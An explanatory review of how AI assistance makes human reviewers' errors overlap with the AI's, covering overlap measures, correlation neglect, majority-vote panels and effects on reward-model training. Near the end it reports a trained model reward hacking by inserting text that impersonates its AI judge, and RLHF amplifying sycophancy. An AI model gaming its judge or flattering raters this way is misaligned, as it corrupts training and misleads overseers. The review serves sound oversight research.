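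The DeepMind fact-checking study has enough data for a rough version of this calculation. On its 280 low-confidence sentences, unassisted reviewers and the assistant were both wrong on the same sentence about 15% of the time. For reviewers who saw the assistant's full output, the figure was about 22%. So roughly 70% of the errors that the second group shared with the assistant would probably have occurred without its help. Without the unassisted group for comparison, a researcher might have attributed all of them to the assistant.

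Contact can also matter more than a shared way of thinking. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzes 1,894 human forecasters in 281 teams, adjusting for question difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy. Forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common were wrong together no more often than those with different training. Training was assigned at random, but teams may not have been, so people who already thought alike may have ended up together.

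### Measures of overlap

The simplest measure compares how often both judges are wrong with how often they would be if their errors were independent:

both-wrong ratio = share of items both get wrong / (reviewer's error rate × AI's error rate)

A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance predicts.

Another option is the correlation of correctness. Score each judge 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculate the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, this is

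correlation = (share both right − a₁a₂) / √(a₁(1 − a₁) × a₂(1 − a₂))

Error consistency applies Cohen's kappa to the same scores. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people. Here "agreement" means that both judges are right or both are wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

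expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has the same form but changes both terms. For observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two judges give to each option, add up the products, and average over all items. For expected agreement, they assume that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options:

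expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the first and second judges give to the right answer. If a reviewer states no probabilities, the option they chose counts as 100%.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI each label claims "accurate", "disputed" or "unsupported". The reviewer is right on 75% of claims and the AI on 85%, and both are wrong on 8%. Error consistency is 0.26 whichever wrong labels they choose. CAPA is 0.30 if they always choose the same label when both are wrong, 0.19 if they do so half the time, and 0.07 if they never do. With only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so CAPA without stated probabilities equals error consistency.

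*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This works for exam questions with several options but not for true-or-false claims, where two wrong answers are always identical.

The next table applies the measures to the running example. The middle column changes one assumption. Unassisted reviewers are still right on 75% of all claims, but they do better on claims the AI gets right (80%) than on claims it gets wrong (46.7%), because some claims are hard for everyone.

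| | Unassisted, errors independent of the AI's | Unassisted, some claims hard for both | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's accuracy | 75% | 75% | 83.75% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 8% | 12% |
| Both wrong if independent | 3.75% | 3.75% | 2.4% |
| Both-wrong ratio | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Correlation of correctness | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Shared answer is right | 94.4% | 89.5% | 87.1% |

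If the middle column described the unassisted reviewers, assistance would have added only 4 shared errors per 100 claims, instead of 8.25. The baseline should therefore be the actual overlap between unassisted reviewers' errors and the AI's, not the overlap expected if the errors were independent.

### What high accuracy does to the measures

When both judges are very accurate, the both-wrong ratio depends on a few items. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of 1,000 items and a reviewer on 98%. If their errors were independent, we would expect 0.2 shared errors, so a single shared error gives a ratio of 5.

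Error consistency has a different problem. It can't reach 1 if the two judges' accuracies differ, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) works out in detail. If an AI is right on 95% of items, and a reviewer is right on 75% and makes all of the AI's errors, their errors overlap as much as possible, but error consistency is only 0.27. The correlation of correctness also has a ceiling, which is 0.40 in this case. If one judge is perfect and the other isn't, error consistency is zero.

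Assistance usually brings a reviewer's accuracy closer to the AI's, which raises the highest possible error consistency between them. In the running example, that maximum is 0.69 for unassisted reviewers and 0.95 for assisted ones, so part of any rise in error consistency could come from the higher maximum. It is harder to misread a comparison of the number of errors that assisted and unassisted reviewers share with the AI.

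Klein and colleagues prove, though, that when two judges are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of answers one copied from the other, if the rest are independent. The assisted reviewers in the running example are nearly as accurate as the AI, so their error consistency of 0.73 suggests that they copied its verdict on roughly three-quarters of claims. That is close to the truth, since a reviewer who is 75% accurate when not copying would get the same results by copying the AI on 80% of the claims it gets right and 73% of those it gets wrong.

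All these measures need many items. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider when accuracy was very high. With few items and very accurate judges, estimates tended to be too low.

### What varying difficulty does to them

None of these measures accounts for how difficult the items are. If two judges both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones, they will appear to share errors even if neither has influenced the other.

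Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this can matter. They studied claims that AI models make the same mistakes as one another, using the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 exam questions and a larger set of models on harder questions. They fitted a model from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = Φ(discrimination × ability + easiness)

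Ability belongs to the AI model being tested, and discrimination and easiness belong to the question. Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a percentage. The researchers then looked for correlation in what the formula left unexplained. The correlations were strong when every question had the same easiness, as they also were under Goel and colleagues' method and the method from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When easiness could vary between questions, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

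Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so the models may share errors that the analysis attributes to difficulty. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among those models almost vanished, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as models from other developers were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

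The same problem arises with assisted reviewers. If a researcher estimates difficulty from people who have all seen the AI's verdicts, every claim on which a wrong verdict misled them will look hard, and the results won't show the errors they adopted from the AI. Researchers should estimate difficulty from people who haven't seen the AI's output.

The disagreement also matters for anyone hoping a different AI will catch what the first one missed. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They think difficulty is not the main reason, because similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. Given Jo and colleagues' results, the trend is plausible but its size is uncertain.

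### Fake photographs as legal evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured the overlap between the errors of people and AI models when none of them had seen another's answers. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators produce imitations of each. Then 136 people without special training each judged 20 images, and four AI models judged all 1,400.

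Correctness correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports similar overlap between people and models on a very different task, recognizing objects in distorted images, with error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45. So it's normal for people and AI to share some errors that neither got from the other.

Tan and colleagues call the errors of people and models "largely uncorrelated", which seems too strong. The majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Only the majority of models was wrong on another 18.8%, and only the majority of people was wrong on 10.4%. If these figures all refer to the same images, the observed overlap is nearly twice the 8.7% or so expected from independent errors.

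The real overlap could be even greater, because each image received fewer than two human judgments on average. One person's answer depends on attention and luck as well as on how deceptive the image is, and this noise lowers the correlation. The models also answered only once per image, but with a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so noise affects the comparison between models much less.

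The study also shows how differences in difficulty can produce shared errors. All four models missed the same 38.8% of synthetic images. Tan and colleagues compare this with the 9.9% they would expect from independent models with average detection rates. But on average, the models caught 97.6% of the images from one generator and only 5.9% of those from another. If the models' errors were independent within each generator, the published detection rates imply that all four would miss about 29% of synthetic images. Two-thirds of the apparent excess over 9.9% therefore arises because some generators' images are much harder to detect.

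People and models found the same two generators' images easiest to detect, which accounts for some of the overlap between them. They also differed in useful ways. The models never called a real photograph fake, whereas people did so 36% of the time. But all four models confidently called a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes real, while one person rejected it, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food that way.

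Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also found that AI reviewers' scores for scientific papers correlated more with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). These scores are opinions with no gold label to check them against, so the correlations show overlap in judgment but not necessarily in error.

### A model of overlapping evidence

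A reviewer who makes some of the same errors as the AI even when working alone should treat the AI's agreement as weaker confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what happens if people don't make this adjustment.

In the model, each claim is true or false with equal probability, and the evidence about it consists of separate cues. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant principle or the memory of a similar problem. The reviewer and the AI each have some of the cues. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the reviewer already has. If λ is 0.8, a fifth of the AI's cues are new to the reviewer.

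Each side adds up its cues into one number, a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favors "true" and negative if it favors "false". The more cues someone has, the greater their capability, written τ. The accuracy of a person or AI working alone is

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ / 2))

A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and a capability of 0.3 gives 65.1%.

The assisted reviewer combines the two numbers as

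w_H × own evidence + w_A × AI's evidence

and answers "true" if the result is positive. The weights depend on two traits. Correlation awareness, α, is how far the reviewer allows for the overlap, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (allowing for it fully). Ignoring it is called correlation neglect. Trust, β, multiplies the AI's evidence, and a β of 1 gives that evidence its full weight. With τ_H for the reviewer's capability and τ_A for the AI's, the weights are

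w_H = (τ_H − ατ_Aλ) / (τ_H − α²τ_Aλ²)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²τ_Aλ²)

and the accuracy of the assisted reviewer is Φ(r), where

r = (w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A) / √(2 × (w_H²τ_H + w_A²τ_A + 2w_Hw_Aτ_Aλ))

The last term under the square root is the penalty for overlap. It grows with λ because a misleading cue that the reviewer and the AI share pushes both their numbers in the wrong direction.

Take a reviewer with a capability of 1 who ignores overlap and fully trusts an AI with a capability of 0.3. Both weights are then 1. If λ is 0.8,

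r = 1.3 / √(2 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.48)) = 0.689

and accuracy is 75.5%, slightly below the 76.0% that the reviewer would achieve alone. The AI has mostly repeated what the reviewer already knew, and the reviewer has counted it twice. With no overlap, the same AI would raise accuracy to 79.0%. A reviewer who allowed for the overlap correctly would reach 76.2%, so an AI this redundant has little to offer anyone.

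For reviewers who ignore overlap, the model has three regions. Kong and colleagues call them impairment, where the person alone is most accurate, complementarity, where the person with the AI is, and automation, where the AI alone is. When λ is above 1 − β/2, impairment occurs if the AI's capability is below

τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

Automation begins when it rises above

τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

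With full trust, an overlap of 0.8 and a reviewer capability of 1, these boundaries are 0.6 and 1.16.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% | Impairment |
| 0.9 | 74.9% | 76.0% | 76.9% | Complementarity |
| 1.2 | 78.1% | 76.0% | 77.8% | Automation |

More overlap narrows the middle region from both sides. If λ is 1, the region shrinks to a single point, where the person and the AI are equally capable.

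Lower trust has opposite effects at the two boundaries, so no single level of trust is best for every assistant. If the reviewer in the first row gave the AI's evidence half its weight, accuracy would rise from 75.5% to 76.1%, because the reviewer would double-count less. With a strong AI, the same reduction in weight discards useful evidence, and the AI overtakes the assisted reviewer sooner.

Correlation neglect causes small losses in this model. For a fully trusting reviewer who is 76% accurate alone, an AI that shares 80% of its evidence with the reviewer can lower accuracy by at most about 0.6 percentage points, and one that shares all of it by at most about 1.3. Double counting alone is unlikely to explain large average losses, because those would require people to give the AI's evidence more than its full weight.

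### Estimates from exam questions

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI recommended a definite option.

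Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, significantly below the AI's 88.4%, which puts them in the automation region. People using Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the AI's 78.7%.

Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285, a low level of trust that means people gave the AI's evidence between a quarter and a third of the weight it deserved. A different method gave 0.254. People still followed GPT-4o on 70% of the questions where they disagreed with it. This is compatible with low trust because GPT-4o's estimated capability was about five times that of the participants, so its evidence can outweigh theirs even when heavily discounted.

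The estimate of correlation awareness is much less certain. One method put it at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest possible value, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their data identify it only weakly. This is because awareness appears in the formula for w_A only in combination with overlap, which their preferred method put at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. People who share so little evidence with an AI should behave almost identically whether or not they allow for the overlap.

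The other method estimated the overlap at 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing the order. These values don't fit the cue model, because if GPT-4o has five times as much evidence as a person, that person can't hold nearly half of it.

Kong and colleagues still conclude that people did not ignore overlap completely, but the evidence is thin. One of their three arguments is that measured overlap was always above zero, but that shows only that overlap existed, not that people noticed it. Another is that the model fitted far worse when they set awareness to zero. But setting awareness to zero also means assuming that people give full weight to their own evidence, so the poor fit could mean that people's stated confidence was a bad guide to what they knew.

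Overlap also varied by subject, at about 0.20 for math, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning, so a measurement from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Double counting should matter more when the reviewer and the AI look at the same thing. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality. Some radiologists read the same case under both conditions, at least two weeks apart, and others read each case first without the AI and then with it. These designs show how each radiologist's opinion changed, and how it related to the AI's estimate before the radiologist had seen it.

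The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. They did better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had, did improve their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of their own although both came largely from the same X-ray. The paper proves that someone who only underweights an AI still benefits from seeing its prediction, but ignoring the dependence can make a well-informed person worse off.

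Suppose a shadow on an X-ray looks slightly suspicious to both the radiologist and the AI. Because both suspicions come from the same shadow, the AI's should change the radiologist's mind very little. If the suspicions were independent, together they would justify a fairly confident diagnosis.

This is better evidence of correlation neglect than the ChatBench estimates, because the researchers could compare each radiologist's opinions with and without the AI on the same cases. The evidence still depends on a statistical model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs, and the gold labels were the averaged opinions of five expert radiologists, who may have shared some of the participants' errors.

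Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would make sense to give the AI's help to many more of them.

### When shared errors are harmless

A reviewer who rightly follows a good AI will share its few errors, so a shared error is not always a sign of bad reviewing. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 claims and a reviewer alone would be right on 75. If the reviewer accepts every verdict, they share all 5 of the AI's errors. Error consistency is then 1, the worst possible score, even though the reviewer makes 5 errors instead of 25.

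ChatBench supports this reply. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between a person's answer and GPT-4o's, using the person's confidence and GPT-4o's usual accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o on 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%. People would therefore have been more accurate if they had followed GPT-4o more often, even though they would have shared more of its errors. The same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, perhaps because people could see flaws in its responses that the rule didn't account for.

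*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a similar result in quiz teams of people and AIs. People working alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly, while the teams answered 81.7%. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers. Some people abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one, but far more replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

A fair evaluation of assistance therefore weighs the errors reviewers adopt from the AI against the errors it helps them avoid. In the running example, assistance prevents 17 errors on claims the AI gets right and adds a net 8.25 on those it gets wrong, so it is worthwhile judged by accuracy alone. Complementarity is also possible despite shared errors. Campagner and colleagues found in clinical data that human-AI teams could still outperform both the person and the AI when people sometimes adopted the AI's errors, as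 long as the person and the AI made sufficiently different errors to begin with.

The reply fails when someone relies on the reviewer as a check on the AI. A publisher who prints only what both the assistant and a reviewer have approved might calculate, from their separate accuracies, that 5.6% of these joint verdicts are wrong. That would be right if the reviewers had not seen the assistant's verdicts. For the assisted reviewers in the running example, the figure is 12.9%, even though each of them is more accurate than those unassisted reviewers.

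## Combining the judgments of several assisted reviewers

A publisher who wants more protection can have several people review each claim and accept the majority's judgment. Panel accuracy is the share of claims that the majority judges correctly. It can be far higher than one reviewer's accuracy or barely higher, depending on whether the reviewers tend to be wrong about the same claims.

### Why a majority can beat its members

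*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) states the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which describes a favorable case for combining judgments between two options. If voters judge independently and each has the same above-50% chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

In the running example, each unassisted reviewer is right 75% of the time. If three such reviewers make errors independently, all three are right on 42.2% of claims (0.75³) and exactly two are right on another 42.2% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the majority is right on 84.4%. The majority does better than a single reviewer because two reviewers who are right outvote one who is wrong.

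Assisted reviewers often do repeat it, because they have all seen the same wrong verdict.

| Reviewers on the panel | Panel accuracy, unassisted | Panel accuracy, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83.75% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 85.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

Assistance raises the accuracy of each reviewer from 75% to 83.75% but lowers the accuracy of a panel of nine from 95.1% to 85.3%. On the 85 claims the AI gets right, nine assisted reviewers almost never produce a wrong majority. On the 15 it gets wrong, each reviewer has only a 20% chance of being right, and the panel reaches a correct majority about 2% of the time. Nine assisted reviewers do slightly worse than three because a larger panel is less likely to reach a correct majority when each member is probably wrong. The assistant alone is right on 85% of claims, so the nine reviewers improve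 on it by 0.3 percentage points.

### The effective number of reviewers

If n reviewers with accuracy m judge independently, the share of correct votes has a variance of m(1 − m)/n. If correctness has a correlation of r between each pair of reviewers, the variance is larger:

variance = m(1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A smaller panel of independent reviewers would have the same variance. Its size is the effective number of reviewers:

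effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For interchangeable reviewers, r is the variance of p between claims divided by the total variance. It is higher when errors are concentrated on the same claims, which also makes the reviewers agree more often. Assisted reviewers in the running example have an r of 0.0717 / 0.1361, or about 0.53, so nine of them are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Hiring more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.9.

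The effective number measures how much the vote varies, which is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in an approximation based on the bell curve:

panel accuracy ≈ Φ((m − 0.5) / √(m(1 − m) / effective number))

This gives 95.8% for nine unassisted reviewers, close to the true 95.1%, but 88.5% for nine assisted ones, about three points above the true 85.3%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the general problem that panels with the same correlation between pairs of voters can have very different accuracies. Suppose nine reviewers have the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation as the assisted ones, but they are correlated because they all copy one colleague on a random 53% of claims and judge the rest independently. Their majority would be right on 91.1% of claims, compared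 with 85.3% for the assisted reviewers. Researchers who have enough judgments per item should therefore calculate panel accuracy directly.

The drop from 95.1% to 85.3% is also a high-end estimate, because it rests on the assumption that unassisted reviewers share errors only as often as chance predicts. In the earlier variant of the example, where some claims are hard for everyone, nine unassisted reviewers are equivalent to 5.6 independent ones and their panel accuracy is 89.6%, so assistance lowers panel accuracy by 4.3 percentage points instead of 9.8. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote of unassisted reviewers was right on 80.6% of sentences, whereas three independent reviewers with the same individual accuracy would have reached 84.5%.

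### When everyone agrees

A unanimous panel is reassuring only if its members could easily have disagreed. Nine unassisted reviewers with independent errors agree unanimously on only 7.5% of claims, and about 0.005% of those unanimous judgments are wrong. Nine assisted reviewers agree unanimously on 55.6% of claims, and 3.6% of those judgments are wrong.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that independent advisers often disagree even when they are very accurate. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. Too little disagreement can therefore be a sign that reviewers' judgments are not independent. Nine independent reviewers with 83.75% accuracy would be unanimous on about 20% of claims, far fewer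 than the assisted panel's 55.6%. Easy questions also reduce disagreement, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, so a researcher has to allow for difficulty before attributing high agreement to dependence.

Panels of AI models have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' correctness was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% Kohli calculates for independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

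Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of task, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to AI judges. But the comparison favors people, because the gold label was the most common answer among 100 annotators, and the simulated human panels used answers from those same annotators. The most common answer among the annotators was therefore correct by definition, while all nine models could be wrong on the same item.

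### Trainees reading lung scans

In two experiments at a teaching hospital in China, *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that assistance made people's errors less alike, the opposite of what the running example assumes. Medical trainees with no experience reading scans judged whether nodules in 30 lung scans were cancerous. The gold labels were unusually good, because surgery had confirmed every cancer and the benign nodules had stayed unchanged for three years. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

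All the trainees attended a lecture and a workshop before the task. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 336 of them to have the AI's help during the workshop, during the task, during both or not at all. The AI outlined the nodule, gave a probability of cancer and listed measurements such as volume. In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had this help only for the first 15 scans of the task. Another group had only the outline and the probability, and only during the workshop. The results of the second experiment cover the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without AI.

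The researchers then calculated how every possible panel of three trainees from the same group would have voted. The "dependence penalty" is the panel accuracy expected if the trainees' errors were independent, minus the actual panel accuracy. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, the researchers counted how many others in the group also got it wrong. The "common-error index" is the average of these counts.

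| AI help | One trainee | Panel of three | Panel if errors were independent | Dependence penalty (points) | Common-error index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | | |
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 47.1 |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Training and task | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 21.2 |
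| **Second experiment** | | | | | |
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 | 31.9 |
| First 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 | 18.4 |
| Reduced help in training | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 | 29.4 |

AI help during the task improved individuals and improved panels even more. Forming a panel of three added 2.7 points for trainees without AI and 7.1 points for those with help during the task. Trainees who had help in both phases were slightly less accurate individually than the AI, but their panels exceeded the AI's 83.3%, so they achieved complementarity only by voting. Help in training alone improved individuals but slightly raised the penalty.

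The main reason seems to be that trainees without AI shared a misconception. Based on the published recall and accuracy, each of them called about 43% of benign nodules cancerous. A majority vote only lowered this to 41.5% because they were making the same false alarms. With the AI's help during the task, the rate dropped to about 20% for individuals and 13.2% for panels. However, these panels missed 21.6% of cancers, compared with 17.5% for panels without AI.

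A majority vote also usually removed the AI's own mistakes, because trainees who had its help only during the task went against it 66.7% of the time when it was wrong and 22.8% of the time when it was right. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) similarly reports that the AI's false alarms misled some of the pathologists, but most of these false alarms didn't mislead a majority.

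A majority vote corrects an AI error that persuades fewer than half of the reviewers, but if the error persuades more than half, the group's verdict is wrong too. In the running example, a wrong AI verdict persuades 80% of them. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, reviewers who saw the assistant's full output were right on about 45% of the low-confidence sentences it got wrong, which is close to the 50% dividing line.

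### Testing the two measures

Both of He and colleagues' measures can fall just because people become more accurate. If trainees make fewer errors, each error has fewer others to coincide with, so the common-error index drops even if the errors are no more scattered. The dependence penalty can rise as accuracy improves from a moderate level, but it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, because the actual and the independent panel are then both nearly perfect.

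The published figures allow a rough check. If errors were spread evenly over the scans, the index would be the error rate times the number of other people in the group (83 in the first experiment, 79 in the second). The correlation of correctness can be estimated from how far the real index exceeds this value. The last column of the next table shows the penalty each group would have had at its own accuracy but with the correlation of the group without AI. This calculation assumes that the chance of a correct answer varies between scans according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions.

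| AI help | Index if errors were spread evenly | Implied correlation | Actual penalty | Penalty at the no-AI group's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| None | 26.7 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Task only | 20.3 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Training only | 24.1 | 0.29 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Training and task | 15.5 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| None | 17.5 | 0.23 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
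| First 15 scans | 9.7 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Reduced help in training | 13.9 | 0.24 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The main finding of the first experiment still holds. Higher accuracy alone would have raised the penalty for trainees with AI help during the task, but the penalty fell by more than half. Three trainees without AI are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and three with AI help during the task are equivalent to about 2.6.

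The second experiment gives weaker support. The index fell by 42% in the group that had help with the first 15 scans, but higher accuracy alone would have lowered it by about 45%. However, the penalty fell to 2.6 points, lower than the 4.3 points expected from higher accuracy alone.

The claim that help in training makes errors more alike is even less well supported. In the first experiment, the penalty rose by 1.3 points, but higher accuracy alone would produce about half of that rise. The index and the implied correlation both fell. He and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for all the differences in penalty, but these come from comparing 5,000 simulated sets of panels per group, and running more simulations can make even a small difference significant. The underlying data come from 30 scans in one experiment and 15 in the other, so a few different scans could have changed the result.

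### Judgments that train AI models

Shared errors cause a further problem when developers use people's judgments to train a model. Developers usually first train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers to history questions, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong but cites an impressive source. If each rater independently makes a mistake 25% of the time, 75% of the labels favor the correct answer. With 100 labels, the 95% interval around that share is ±8.5 points, and with 10,000 it is ±0.85. The mistakes weaken the preference for the correct answer but don't reverse it, so more labels make the right conclusion more certain.

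If all the raters instead use an assistant that gives too much weight to impressive sources, and only 20% of their labels favor the correct answer, collecting 10,000 labels does not change that share. The developers get a very precise estimate of the wrong preference. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log odds of preferring one to the other. The correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's is therefore ln(0.75 / 0.25) = +1.10 when the raters' mistakes are scattered and ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39 when the mistakes are shared.

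*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument for biases that raters share because they work under the same conditions. Neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but a reward model is likely to absorb a consistent bias, and a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent this. Even a small bias can matter. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the more flattering one 53% of the time instead of 50%. The rewards then differ by only 0.12. A common form of training multiplies the odds of giving the flattering answer by e^(0.12/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. With a β of 0.05, a model that used to give each answer half the time would give the flattering one about 92% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also traces such biases to the learned reward, and optimization can then amplify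 them.

AI suggestions can bias reviewers' labels in the same direction. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labeled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were subjective, so the changed labels weren't necessarily wrong, but a developer could easily mistake the higher score for a better model.

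AISI asks whether pooling several raters' judgments and weighting them by confidence could improve training. Pooling reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Weighting by confidence helps if people are less sure when they are wrong, but the participants in *Confirmation bias* often became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing research, so weighting could make shared errors count for more.

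### Training against a fixed judge

Training also leads a model to find its judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2% of bad answers. If a model produces 100 different bad answers, there is an 87% chance that the judge will approve at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the approval was a random slip, the judge will probably reject the same answer next time, so training won't keep reinforcing it. If the approval came from a consistent blind spot, the judge will keep approving the answer, and training will make it more common. A judge's low error rate on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that its error rate will be low after training.

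In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report an example of this. They trained a Gemini model on math problems, using the approval of a weaker, fixed Gemini model (the judge) as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. The model's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and about 30% of the way through training it was doing this roughly 90% of the time.

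The researchers ran the judge eight times on each solution and averaged its votes. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of the judge's blind spots, which are the same in all eight votes. Combining the votes of reviewers who share an assistant has much the same problem.

Kenton and colleagues had more success when they added a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong and earned more reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. Training took longer with the critic, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticisms because it otherwise won by writing long ones. The limit may have stopped it from explaining subtle mistakes.

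Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Their experiment used an AI judge on problems with clear answers. Human raters vary more than one fixed model does, but giving them all the same assistant reduces that variation.

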